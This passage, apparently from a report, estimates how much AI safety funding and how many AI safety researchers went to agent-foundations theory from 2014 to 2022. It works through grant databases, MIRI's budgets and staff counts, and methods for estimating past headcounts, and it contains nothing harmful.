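- OpenAI's $150,000 for 2015 assumes half a researcher for a full year, but OpenAI launched only in December. Leaving it out raises the 2015 share from 70% to 75%.

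Conceptual work matters at least as much as either of these. Counting Kumar's, Russell's and Christiano's FLI awards as theory raises the 2016 share to 43%. The spreadsheet's note on OpenAI assumes that one person, identified only by initials, worked there full time. That person is probably Christiano, and counting his $300,000 as conceptual work too would raise the share to 49%. This is an upper limit on his conceptual work, since he was also involved in the experiments that produced the backflipping robot.

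Farquhar's staff estimates for the end of 2016 allow a rough test of his warning about high company salaries. MIRI had seven research fellows, and DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers. The spreadsheet implies 1.5 more at OpenAI and 0.5 at Google Brain. If DeepMind is counted as having 3.5, MIRI had 56% of the researchers at these four organisations and 53% of the spending, so in Farquhar's data salaries barely affect the balance between them.

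The reason is that MIRI's cost per researcher was not especially low. It paid modest salaries ($70,000 in 2016 for its executive director), but its whole budget divided by seven researchers comes to about $260,000 each. Farquhar's tenfold difference in cost may apply to someone leaving a poorly funded project, but on his own figures a researcher who moved from MIRI to OpenAI would cost only about 15% more. However, he assumed the $300,000 cost of a company researcher, so the test cannot rule out a larger salary effect. If company researchers cost $600,000 each, the theory share of all technical spending in 2016 would be 29%, with no change in the number of people.

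Academic salaries could have the opposite effect. Farquhar did not estimate how many people worked on the university projects, and many of these projects may have employed students or junior researchers. At an assumed $100,000 per person, the $1.2 million he recorded for academic technical work in 2016, including CHAI, would have paid for about 12 full-time researchers. MIRI's seven would then be 29% of the technical total, although MIRI accounted for 39% of the spending. If academic researchers cost that little, the spending figures make the field look more theoretical than a headcount would.

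## Counting grants by funder, 2015 to 2022

Farquhar's budget estimates stop in 2017, but the field's main charitable funders have published their grants for 2022 and beyond. The theory share is much lower in grant records than in budgets. Farquhar forecast that MIRI would account for 37% of technical safety spending in 2017. Open Philanthropy's main grants to MIRI totaled $14.6 million, about 6% of what it gave to AI safety through the end of 2022. The gap is partly due to the growth of machine learning research after 2017. But Open Philanthropy also paid for less than half of MIRI's work, and most of MIRI's other income does not appear in any large funder's database.

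### From a list of grants to a yearly share

An itemised grant is a stated sum from one funder to one recipient at one date. Turning a list of them into a theory share takes five steps:

1. Collect the grants, with the funder, recipient, purpose, amount, date and term of each.
2. Label each grant by its purpose. If it is for general support, label it by what the recipient was working on at the time.
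3. Divide each multi-year grant over the years of its term.
4. Where one funder gave money to another to pass on, keep only the final grants.
5. For each year, divide the agent foundations money by the chosen total.

Labelling grants needs the most care, because the recipient's name is a poor guide to a grant's purpose. In June 2018 Open Philanthropy granted $100,000 over two years, through MIRI, to AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about advanced AI. It later gave AI Impacts another $50,000, also through MIRI. Labelling all money that passed through MIRI as agent foundations would count this strategy research as theory. It would also count as theory $150,000 for MIRI's retraining project, which Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* describes as stipends and guidance for programmers considering a move into AI safety.

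The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university research groups, raises a similar problem. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $705,000 over two years to support CHAI, partly by paying machine learning researchers whom BERI had hired. The grant looks like money for a support organisation if classified by recipient, but its purpose was technical research, and it belongs under whatever label the estimator gives CHAI.

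Grant titles can also mislead. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $2.0 million for a programme called Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars. A keyword search for "theory" would pick up this grant, but the programme trains new researchers in many kinds of alignment work. Classifying grants by an organisation's later reputation can mislead too. One dataset from 2026 files Redwood Research's grants from 2021 onwards under AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users, although Redwood had a formal control agenda only by 2023. This doesn't change the theory share, because Redwood's earlier work was also ML safety. Classifying by later reputation would matter more for MIRI, which moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

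Money that passes through two funders can be counted twice. Open Philanthropy's database lists its contribution to FLI's 2015 round, and FLI's awards include the same money. Open Philanthropy's entry is the one to delete, because only the awards show what the money was for. The same correction applies to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes small grants. In 2023 it received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and gave roughly $4.3 million to AI safety. Adding the two would give about $7.4 million, but only about $4.3 million reached people doing the work.

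### What each database contains

Open Philanthropy's database lists each grant's title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. It doesn't list the research agenda or how long the grant runs, so anyone who needs those details has to open each grant's page. All the AI grants share one focus area, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", which includes both technical research and governance. In 2022 it included $4.8 million for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to work on AI governance. The median AI safety grant is about $257,000.

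The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began making grants in 2019, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. Its median AI safety grant is $100,000. Longterm Wiki's copy of SFF's records lists the grant round, the source of the money and the "receiving charity". The receiving charity legally takes the money but may not be the project that spends it, so an entry that lists MIRI needs checking to see whether the money was for MIRI's own work. SFF also funds work outside AI, including protection against pandemics.

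The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is one of the Effective Altruism Funds, a group of funds for donors who want their giving to do as much good as possible. Its median AI safety grant is $25,000, often for an individual who is studying, changing careers or researching independently. Theory needs little equipment, so a lone theorist is more likely to appear among LTFF's grantees than among those of the larger funders. These grants are too small to change the overall split between theory and empirical work. LTFF had given about $10 million to AI safety by 2023, and if a quarter of that went to agent foundations, it would add $2.5 million to the total for theory over about seven years. LTFF also gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020.

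The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and collapsed along with the exchange that November. The fund's website and grant database have closed, though copies survive. A listed grant may not have reached its recipient, and recipients of money that arrived after 11 August faced demands in the bankruptcy to return it. One of the fund's larger technical grants was $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell for "alignment theory research", which could mean either agent foundations or conceptual work.

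Vipul Naik's Donations List Website covers many donors, including individuals. It lists gifts by donor, recipient, amount, date and cause, and is useful for finding support that the big funders' databases leave out. It can't include gifts that neither the donor nor the recipient made public. It also contains both funders and the funds they support, so anyone estimating totals has to remove regranted money by hand to avoid counting it twice.

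### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy made four main grants to MIRI:

| Award date | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years |

These add up to $14.61 million, or $14.76 million with the retraining grant. The larger total agrees with the EA Forum's online encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which puts the total at over $14.7 million by July 2022.

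Only the first grant came with a research purpose. MIRI (2016) announced that the grant was for the questions in both its agendas, so it was not purely for agent foundations. The other three were for general support and cover the years when MIRI took up its undisclosed, programming-heavy projects. The $14.6 million total is therefore the most that could have gone to agent foundations.

Two of the amounts vary between records. MIRI (2019) first announced that year's grant as $2,112,500. Open Philanthropy added $540,000 in November, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* now lists the combined sum under the original February date. Two people who downloaded the database at different times could therefore have figures for the same grant that differ by about a quarter.

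Open Philanthropy lists the 2020 grant to MIRI as $7,703,750, but Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists it as $6,243,750. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. MIRI (2020) explained that the other $1.46 million was to come through a new partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy then decided not to go ahead with the partnership, and other funders supplied the money. Anyone who counted the two records as separate grants would credit MIRI with $13.9 million in a single month.

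The next table, in millions of dollars, compares two ways of dating the four grants. The first counts each grant in full in the year of its award. The second spreads each grant evenly over the months of its term, starting with the month of the award (for the 2016 grant, September, when MIRI announced it). The last two columns show MIRI's total spending, from its tax filings, and how much of that spending the spread grants would cover.

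| Year | By award date | Spread over term | MIRI's spending | Covered by spread grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.76 | 9% |
| 2017 | 3.75 | 0.65 | 2.12 | 30% |
| 2018 | 0 | 1.25 | 3.66 | 34% |
| 2019 | 2.65 | 2.47 | 6.05 | 41% |
| 2020 | 7.70 | 5.79 | 7.72 | 75% |
| 2021 | 0 | 3.96 | 6.81 | 58% |
| 2022 | 0 | 0.32 | 5.33 | 6% |
| Total | 14.61 | 14.61 | 33.45 | 44% |

Counting grants by award date makes it seem that agent foundations received nothing in 2018, 2021 and 2022, although MIRI spent millions of dollars in each of those years. Spreading each grant over the years it covers fills the gaps in 2018 and 2021, but not the one in 2022.

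*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* states Open Philanthropy's aim of covering about half of MIRI's budget. The grant provided $1.25 million a year, half of the $2.5 million at the top of MIRI's forecast for 2017. MIRI then grew so quickly that the same annual amount covered only a third of its spending in 2018. For 2020 and 2021 together, MIRI expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60% of its budget. The share calculated from the table is 67%, because the table also includes the last nine months of the 2017 grant, which MIRI left out of its calculation.

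Open Philanthropy made much larger machine learning grants. In March 2017 it awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. CHAI received $5.6 million at its launch in 2016 and about $11 million more in 2021. Redwood Research, a non-profit that opened in Berkeley in 2021 to do experimental safety research, received $9.4 million that year and $10.7 million in August 2022. Those two grants came to $20.1 million, more than Open Philanthropy had given MIRI in total.

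### How single grants set the share

Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants came to $43.2 million in 2017. If its $3.75 million for MIRI all counts as agent foundations, the theory share of that total is

$$\frac{3.75}{43.2} \approx 9\%$$

Without the OpenAI grant, the total falls to $13.2 million and the share triples:

$$\frac{3.75}{43.2 - 30} \approx 28\%$$

The grant could be left out because it was general support for a company that mostly built AI systems. Farquhar forecast about $5.7 million of technical safety spending for the entire field in 2017, so OpenAI can hardly have spent an extra $10 million a year on safety alone. Open Philanthropy also hoped to influence how OpenAI behaved and planned to judge the grant partly on that. But leaving out the whole grant assumes that OpenAI's safety team received none of it. If a tenth of the money went to safety research, the share would be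 23%. That tenth is a guess, but 23% to 28% describes the research Open Philanthropy funded that year better than 9% does.

Spreading each grant over the period it covers doesn't remove the problem. Ten months of the OpenAI grant fall in 2017, which puts $8.3 million in that year, compared with $0.65 million for MIRI. If CHAI spent its $5.6 million launch grant over two years, MIRI's share of the 2017 money for these three recipients is 5% with OpenAI included and 19% without it. If CHAI took five years, the shares are 6% and 37%, so the assumed spending period makes a large difference only when OpenAI is excluded.

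In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000 instead because it had doubts about the research. That grant was 8% of the $6.6 million Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year, and most of the rest went to CHAI. If it had given MIRI the full $3 million, the theory share would have been 33%. When a funder makes only a few grants a year, its theory share depends on two or three decisions and can't show a trend.

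### The 2022 grants

By 2022 Open Philanthropy was making enough AI grants for the share to be more meaningful. It made 47 grants under its AI focus area that year, totalling $72.3 million. About $39.1 million went to technical research, including fellowships for doctoral students and a computing cluster. Another $5.1 million supported programmes that train new alignment researchers, and most of the remaining $28.1 million went to governance, forecasting and building up the field.

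Judging by their titles, none of the 21 technical research grants was for agent foundations. The largest, $14.5 million in April, was for "AI alignment projects working with deep learning systems", which by definition excludes agent foundations. ARC received two grants totaling $1.5 million. Counting both grants as conceptual work, and conceptual work as theory, raises theory's share of the funding from zero to 4%. The 4% is an upper limit because ARC had also begun testing AI models for dangerous abilities that year.

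Some grants may have funded a little theory that isn't clear from their titles, particularly grants for training programmes, where people could choose different kinds of research. If a fifth of the training money supported agent foundations, theory's share of the combined funding for technical research and training would be about 2%. Including the last month of MIRI's 2020 grant adds less than one percentage point. So on any reasonable labelling, agent foundations received very little new money from the field's largest donor in 2022.

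But MIRI spent $5.3 million in 2022, largely from savings. Counting that spending instead of the grants, and adding it to Open Philanthropy's $39.1 million, gives a theory share of 12%. This figure is rough because it mixes one organisation's spending with another's awards, some of which covered several years. It still shows that grant records can badly understate how much an organisation spends when it is drawing on past donations.

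Funding for evaluations, which test what AI models can do and whether they behave safely, grew after 2022. The 2026 dataset contains no grants specifically for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million by 2025, most of it from new government institutes. Anyone extending the series past 2022 therefore has to decide whether to include government programmes in the total.

### Why published totals disagree

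Totals for the same funder can differ by more than $100 million. The 2026 dataset, which covers the field since 2005, lists $176.8 million of individual grants from Open Philanthropy, but its annual totals for that funder from 2015 to 2024 add up to $304.5 million. A separate count from the grants database gives about $336 million.

The itemised list is shorter because it is a selection, with 79 entries worth $763.6 million across all funders. Open Philanthropy alone must have made about 200 AI safety grants, since its grants averaged $1.67 million and totalled $336 million in the separate count. Another database holds more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders, though some are for other causes and some are rough estimates. A list of 79 entries can still include most of the money, but it will leave out many small grants of the kind that pay independent theorists.

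Another weakness is that the annual totals vary in scope. The dataset uses a figure for mixed technical work where one exists, and otherwise uses everything the funder gave to AI safety that year. For 2023, Open Philanthropy's technical grants come to $24.6 million, but all its AI safety grants come to about $46 million. For 2024, its database shows about $28 million for technical safety, while Open Philanthropy has given a figure of about $50 million.

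These differences have little effect on the theory share. Subtracting 2023 and 2024 from the $304.5 million leaves between $230 million and $252 million for 2015 to 2022, depending on which figure for 2023 is right. MIRI's $14.6 million is about 6% of either total. Both totals include some governance money, however, so the theory share of Open Philanthropy's technical grants alone would be somewhat higher.

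An annual total can also be smaller than the sum of itemised grants. For LTFF, the dataset's annual totals add up to $3.6 million and its itemised grants to $6.4 million, both well short of the $10 million that LTFF had given to AI safety by another estimate. The dataset's SFF figure is too high. It lists $144 million of "itemised" SFF money, but this is the sum of SFF's yearly giving across all causes from 2020 to 2025. Those yearly sums had reached $85 million by the end of 2023, while SFF's AI safety grants, apparently to the same date, are estimated at about $53 million. Using the all-cause total would make any theory share of AI safety grants too low.

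Pledges are the least reliable figures. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million, but only $18.7 million of AI safety money can be traced to named recipients, and a broader estimate for February to August 2022 is $32 million. FTX's bankruptcy explains only part of the gap, because the fund also supported other causes and much of the pledge was probably never meant for AI safety. If Levine's $1.5 million counts as theory, theory makes up 8% of the traced grants, 5% of the broader estimate and under 1% of the pledge.

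The 2026 dataset has a category for agent foundations grants, but its written results don't include a dollar total for that category. Estimating the total requires adding up individual grants, and MIRI's grants from Open Philanthropy are the natural place to start.

### Money outside the grant databases

MIRI relied heavily on individual donors. Its 2016 fundraiser brought in $589,248 from 251 donors, more than Open Philanthropy's grant that year, and the investor Blake Borgeson separately gave $300,000. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave $15.6 million and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $4 million. Those two gifts made up about 77% of MIRI's income for the year and exceeded the total Open Philanthropy had given it.

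MIRI's income from 2016 to 2022 was $54.1 million. Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Effective Altruism Funds together supplied about $16.3 million of this, or 30%, so their databases don't cover the other 70%. BERI gave $600,000 in 2019 and $300,000 in 2020, a small part of the remainder.

MIRI publishes a list of major donors, including the Thiel Foundation, the software developer Loren Merritt and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currency systems. A longer page names people who gave at least $5,000 and agreed to be acknowledged. The major donor list also includes Jaan Tallinn, whose money reaches MIRI through SFF as well, so adding individual gifts to SFF's grants could count some of his money twice. MIRI's tax filings avoid that problem because they give one total for all donors.

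The largest omission on the empirical side is company laboratories, which pay their safety teams from revenue and investment rather than grants. The most detailed estimate of their spending is about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplies the size of each team by a typical salary, then doubles the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. It is based on 10 to 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, 5 to 20 each at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 5 to 15 at Conjecture, a London start-up. These team sizes are guesses from around 2023, so the estimate is probably somewhat high for 2022.

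The doubling is a compromise between the ratios of total spending to wages at two non-profits, which were 1.6 at MIRI and 3.3 at Redwood. Redwood's ratio was presumably higher in part because experiments need computing power. If a theory group and an experimental group had these ratios and the same number of researchers on the same salaries, the theory group would account for 33% of the spending but 50% of the people. Theory's share of spending is therefore lower than its share of the workforce even where salaries are equal.

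Adding the companies' $32 million to Open Philanthropy's technical grants and MIRI's spending gives about $76 million for 2022. If all of MIRI's work counts as agent foundations, the theory share of that total is 7%, or between 5% and 8% across the range for company spending. Most academic safety groups depended on the same charitable funders. One estimate of their other funding is about $1 million a year, with an upper bound of $64 million. That upper bound includes much research only loosely related to advanced AI, and using it would lower the theory share to 4%.

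## Counting researchers

A headcount gives every researcher equal weight, however much their work costs. It takes four steps:

1. List the organisations that do technical safety research, and the researchers who belong to none of them.
2. Estimate the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. Two people who each work half time on safety make one FTE.
3. Label each organisation by the kind of research it does.
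4. Add up the FTEs in agent foundations and divide by the total.

McAleese counted AI safety researchers in 2022 and again in 2025, but did not calculate the share working on theory. On the 2022 figures, theorists made up 4% of technical safety researchers if only MIRI's staff are counted as theorists, and 32% if everyone outside the listed organisations is counted as well. Estimates for earlier years depend mostly on the growth rate assumed for each organisation.

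### The 2022 count

McAleese estimated that 277 people worked full time on technical safety in 2022. The best sources were organisations' team pages, followed by conversations with staff, counts of authors on safety publications, and LinkedIn.

| Organisation | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Other (no listed organisation) | 80 | 15–150 |
| CHAI | 25 | 5–50 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 |
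| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 |
| MIRI | 10 | 5–20 |
| FHI | 10 | 5–30 |
| 14 smaller groups | 85 | 44–138 |
| Total | 277 | 99–558 |

The range for the total is wider than it needs to be because McAleese added up all the low figures and all the high ones, as if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 200 to 375. Some errors are probably correlated, though, because a stricter definition of safety research would lower every estimate.

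The "other" row matters much more for the theory share than the range does. McAleese filled it by going through everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, over about six months and keeping those who worked at none of the listed organisations. The group included independent researchers such as John Wentworth, participants in training programmes, and graduate students. Wentworth's main project is theoretical work on whether very different minds would learn to divide the world into the same concepts, but many of the trainees and students did experiments.

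| Theorists among the 80 "others" | Agent foundations total | Theory share of technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4% |
| Half | 50 | 18% |
| All | 90 | 32% |

The first and last rows are limits rather than serious estimates. Half is also a guess, and it may be too high even if half of the group wrote about theory, because many of them may not have worked on safety full time. McAleese fitted a curve to the forum's posting record, in which about 80 people had posted once in six months, 16 twice and 6 three times. Someone who posted once in that time could have been a full-time researcher, but could just as easily have had another job. If the group amounted to only 40 FTEs, half of them theorists, the theory share would be 13%.

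Labelling whole organisations also hides some theorists. The smaller groups include three people at a Carnegie Mellon laboratory that studies game theory for AI systems, and two in a Prague group that works partly on formal models of agents made up of smaller agents. Another two, at ARC, did conceptual work. Adding these seven to MIRI's ten raises the lowest estimate from 4% to 6%. But some of MIRI's ten may not belong under agent foundations, because MIRI still did not disclose much of its research.

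MIRI had 4% of the researchers in 2022 but 7% of the estimated spending, although theory usually needs less equipment. It spent about $530,000 for each of the ten researchers McAleese counted, compared with an estimated $275,000 for each of the 277 researchers in the whole field. Neither figure is a researcher's pay, because MIRI's budget also covered other staff and the spending total probably missed many of the independents and students in the "other" row. Still, a budget share can overstate theory's share of the field as well as understate it.

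### The 2025 table

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists each organisation's founding year and research category, such as agent foundations. Readers can calculate each category's share in any year by adding up the organisations that existed then.

There are two versions of the table. The EA Forum version lists Apart Research, which runs research competitions, twice, with 10 and 40 people. A reader pointed this out, and the LessWrong version lists it once, with 30. The LessWrong rows add up to 629, the same total given in that version's text, but the bottom of the table still shows the old total of 645. The shares below use the LessWrong rows.

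| Year | Agent foundations FTEs | All technical FTEs | Theory share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10 | 56 | 18% |
| 2016 | 10 | 108 | 9% |
| 2020 | 12 | 154 | 8% |
| 2022 | 17 | 386 | 4% |

With the EA Forum copy, the total for 2022 is 406 and the theorists' share is still 4%. The 17 theorists are ten at MIRI, five at Dovetail Research, and two at CORAL, which develops a mathematical theory of learning agents. The figure for Dovetail is doubtful because Alex Altair, who runs it, put its size at about two full-time equivalents for 2024, and it is unlikely to have been larger in 2022. Without Dovetail, the 2022 share is 3%.

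The lowest estimate from the 2022 count is also 4%, but this agreement offers limited reassurance because the 2025 table has no row for independent researchers, apart from two people listed by name. Adding the 80 from the earlier count, and counting half of them as theorists, would raise the 2022 share to 12%. This would count a few people twice, since the 2025 table has a separate row for the training programme MATS.

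The two counts also differ on the size of the field, mostly because they include different organisations. Leaving out the "other" row, McAleese found 197 researchers in 2022, but the 2025 table implies 386 for the same year. Nineteen groups appear in both counts for 2022, with 193 researchers in McAleese's count and 243 in the 2025 table, so different figures for the same groups explain about 50 of the difference. The remaining 143 or so researchers belong to groups that McAleese did not list, such as Stanford's Center for AI Safety (20 FTEs) and David Bau's interpretability group (12).

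### Why the 2014 share is so low

Farquhar's budgets gave a theory share of 100% for 2014, compared with 18% here. Both calculations treat MIRI as the only organization working on agent foundations, so the whole difference comes from who else they count as doing technical safety research that year.

| Organisations counted in 2014 | Total FTEs | Theory share |
|---|---|---|
| All in the 2025 table | 56 | 18% |
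| Without DeepMind | 26 | 38% |
| Also without FHI | 16 | 63% |
| MIRI only | 10 | 100% |

DeepMind makes the largest difference. The table lists 30 safety researchers at DeepMind, the number it had in 2025, for every year since the company started in 2010. That number is wrong for 2014, because Farquhar recorded no company spending on safety that year and put DeepMind at only three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016.

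FHI is harder to classify. Farquhar put the whole institute under strategy, while McAleese counted ten of its staff as technical researchers. Five of the last six FTEs are at GoodAI, a Prague company trying to build general AI, and the sixth is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Whether they belong in the total is debatable, but 18% is much too low either way.

### Backcasting

Estimating past staff numbers from present ones is called backcasting. It needs an assumption about how organisations grew. The 2025 table assumes that they did not grow at all, so that a laboratory with 40 people in 2025 had 40 on the day it opened. In the 2022 post, McAleese had assumed steady growth instead. In its simplest form, an organisation starts with one researcher and adds the same number every year:

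$$n(t) = 1 + (N - 1) \times \frac{t - f}{T - f}$$

Here $N$ is the listed size, $f$ is the founding year, and $T$ is the year in which the organisation reached that size. For DeepMind, with 30 researchers in 2025, this gives

$$1 + 29 \times \frac{4}{15} \approx 8.7$$

researchers in 2014. For MIRI and FHI, which the table lists as closed in 2024 (MIRI only as a technical research group), $T$ is 2024.

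The next table applies this formula to every organisation in the 2025 list. The third row also replaces the figures for DeepMind and OpenAI with Farquhar's, which count nobody at either in 2014, and 3.5 people at DeepMind and 1.5 at OpenAI in 2016. The last row uses the shorter list of organisations from the 2022 post, where McAleese started each one at zero.

| Method | Total, 2014 | Theory share, 2014 | Total, 2016 | Theory share, 2016 |
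|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 list, constant size | 56 | 18% | 108 | 9% |
| 2025 list, steady growth | 22 | 28% | 34 | 21% |
| Same, with Farquhar's company figures | 14 | 46% | 25 | 28% |
| 2022 list, steady growth | 19 | 51% | 25 | 43% |

The shares in the last row are probably somewhat too high. After readers commented on the 2022 post, McAleese cut the estimate for MIRI from 15 to 10 but left 15 in the table used for the growth model. Using 10 lowers the shares to 41% and 33%.

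The third row is the best of the four for 2016. The formula happens to give MIRI seven researchers that year, the number of research fellows it had, and the company figures come from people who knew the teams at the time. The row's weakest part is the university groups. The table dates Jacob Steinhardt's and David Krueger's groups to 2016, but McAleese called those dates rough guesses in the earlier post. At constant size, the two groups add 24 people to the 2016 total, more than twice as many as MIRI.

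Theory plausibly accounted for about 28% of researchers in 2016, compared with 39% of spending. Converting Farquhar's academic grants into staff at $100,000 each gives a similar share, 29%. The agreement is partly coincidence, because one total includes FHI and the other includes researchers on FLI awards. Neither calculation supports a share near 9%.

MIRI grew from seven research fellows at the end of 2016 to about ten researchers in 2022, while the listed organisations together grew from about 25 researchers to 197. Theory's share fell because other groups multiplied, not because theorists left the field.

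Steady growth still describes some organisations poorly. MIRI's spending peaked in 2020, so a straight line between its first and last headcounts would miss any peak in staff around that year. Many of the extra staff may have been engineers on its undisclosed projects, and it is unclear how many of them to count as theorists. DeepMind's line overstates its early headcount, because its safety team started years after the company did.

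Backcasting also leaves out groups that disappeared before anyone made the list. Encultured AI, a start-up with two researchers in the 2022 count, is missing from the 2025 table. That table includes only three closed organisations, all of which closed in 2024. A small theory group that dissolved in 2018 would appear in neither list.

### Objections to the backcast

Readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noticed several of these problems. One, who had been around the field in 2015, would have guessed that at most 30 people worked on existential risk from AI that year, and asked whom McAleese was counting. McAleese agreed that the figure of about 50 was too high and blamed the assumption that organisations stay the same size. McAleese said steady growth might be more realistic, though it would not suit organisations that grow quickly and then level off. Applying the growth formula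 to the same list gives 25 people for 2015, which is consistent with the reader's guess.

Other people's guesses from closer to the time also suggest that the constant-size backcast is too high. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, put the number of technical safety researchers at about 30 in 2017. The backcast for that year gives 110 at constant size and 43 with steady growth. A Vox article put the number at about 50 in 2020, when the constant-size total is 154. These were rough guesses (Todd said his was off the top of his head), but the constant-size totals are three to four times higher, which is too large a gap for rough guessing to explain.

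A second reader noted that the 2022 post had implied fewer than 50 researchers in 2016, while the new one implied more than 100. The reader worried that if McAleese kept discovering people who had been working on safety for years, the present count was probably missing people too, perhaps enough to make the true number 50% to 100% higher. McAleese attributed the difference to the new list having more organisations and the new model no longer assuming growth.

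In the tables, the 2022 list with steady growth gives 25 people for 2016, the 2025 list with steady growth gives 34, and the 2025 list at constant size gives 108. The change from steady growth to constant size accounts for about nine tenths of the increase, so the revision is weak evidence that McAleese was missing people.

The same assumption makes later growth look too slow, because it puts too many people in the early years. McAleese's curve shows the number of technical researchers rising 21% a year, which a reader compared unfavourably with 30% to 40% for research on making AI more capable. Growth from 22 people in 2014, the steady-growth figure, to the 197 whom McAleese counted at organisations in 2022 would be about 31% a year.

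Other objections concerned the size of particular teams. One commenter thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people in 2025, not 30, and another was surprised by how few McAleese had found at DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese replied that the figures came from reading the companies' research agendas and publications to find teams that worked on safety full time, which could miss staff who did so occasionally. A researcher at CHAI put its technical staff at about 18, not 10. Using 40 for DeepMind and 18 for CHAI in the 2022 total changes the theory share by less than a percentage point.

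The CHAI researcher's broader criticism was that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out the many academics who work on safety in departments that do not use the label. McAleese accepted this. Most of these academics work on machine learning, so the share of all relevant researchers who work on theory would be lower than any figure in the tables above.

### AI Watch and the 80,000 Hours estimate

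A list of individuals could avoid backcasting if it recorded when each person started and stopped. The closest to this is AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations that Issa Rice began building in October 2017 with funding from Vipul Naik. Naik's Donations List Website is a similar database for donations.

AI Watch has very loose rules for inclusion, and a couple of original blog posts can be enough. Rice also added office managers and other general staff, and listed everyone at an organisation when it was unclear who there worked on AI. But Rice warned that individual researchers, interns and former staff were often missing. In 2022 one user found no entry for Wentworth or for several mentors at MATS, and apparently none for ARC, Conjecture or Apart Research. Whether the theory share is 4% or 18% depends on independent researchers, so these gaps matter more here than in a count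 of the whole field.

AI Watch also has few start and end dates, because Rice found them hard to track down. Without an end date, a person who left in 2016 still appears to be on staff in 2022. Anyone who wanted a yearly series from AI Watch would have to fill in the dates, perhaps from archived team pages, and then label each person's research.

80,000 Hours used the database for a different purpose. Its updated estimate of how many people work directly on preventing an AI catastrophe puts the total for around the end of 2022 at about 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of these people did technical research. The estimate combines three methods:

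| Starting point | Technical FTEs | 90% range | Governance and strategy FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 76–536 | 151 |
| Leech's estimate, adapted | 580 | 125–1,848 | 100 |
| McAleese's 2022 count, adapted | 267 | 110–552 | 81 |

To combine them, 80,000 Hours took the geometric mean, which multiplies the three figures and takes the cube root. For technical research this is

$$\sqrt[3]{196 \times 580 \times 267} \approx 312$$

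An ordinary average would give 348. The geometric mean gives less weight to the one very high figure, which comes from Leech's method and includes academics whose work only partly concerns advanced AI.

The estimate does not separate theory from empirical work, and MIRI's share of researchers depends on which of its totals is used. MIRI's ten researchers are 5% of the technical total from AI Watch, 4% of McAleese's and 2% of Leech's. They are 3% of the combined figure of 312. Counting 40 independent theorists along with MIRI's ten raises the share of that figure to 16%.

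The 80,000 Hours estimate of 400 is not fully independent of McAleese's, since one of its three methods starts from the same count. It also can't show growth, because 80,000 Hours warns that the rise from its previous figure of 300, about two thirds of them technical, reflects a better estimate rather than new recruits. The first estimate took three or four hours of work, and the second took about two days.

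### Counts by research agenda

A count by agenda covers everyone working on a particular line of research, wherever they are employed. It is better for estimating the share of researchers doing theory than a count by organisation, because it can separate a theorist at DeepMind from the rest of the company. Annual surveys of technical safety research, known as shallow reviews, have published such counts since 2023. They start too late to measure the change between 2012 and 2022, but they are useful for checking labels applied to whole organisations.

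The first edition, for 2023, listed about 80 people working on reverse-engineering the inner workings of neural networks and about 63 on testing what models can do. Most of the theoretical agendas had between one and seven people. The agendas in a section on theory had about 69 full-time equivalents in total, but not all of them worked on agent foundations. The total included 11 people at Conjecture who wanted to build AI systems that reason in humanlike steps, four working on how training gives a system its values, and 22 at two groups that study cooperation between AI systems, one of them the Center on Long-Term Risk.

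The total is even harder to settle. The review guessed that about 1,000 people worked on tuning models by optimising their output, for example with human feedback. That includes much of the ordinary work of making a chatbot behave well. Leaving them out, the agendas with a figure add up to about 340. (This omits the review's separate entries for whole laboratories, whose staff mostly appear under agendas already, and counts one agenda that it lists twice only once.)

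| What counts as theory | FTEs | Share without output tuning | Share with output tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole theory section | 69 | 20% | 5% |
| Idealised agents and cooperation | 48 | 14% | 4% |
| Idealised agents only | 26 | 8% | 2% |

The number of theorists depends heavily on how sources classify the cooperation groups. McAleese's 2022 count lists five people at the Center on Long-Term Risk as non-technical, so they are counted neither as theorists nor in the technical total. The 2023 review counts 15 people there and classifies them as theorists. A direct comparison of the two sources would therefore show a surge in theory that comes mostly from reclassifying one organisation.

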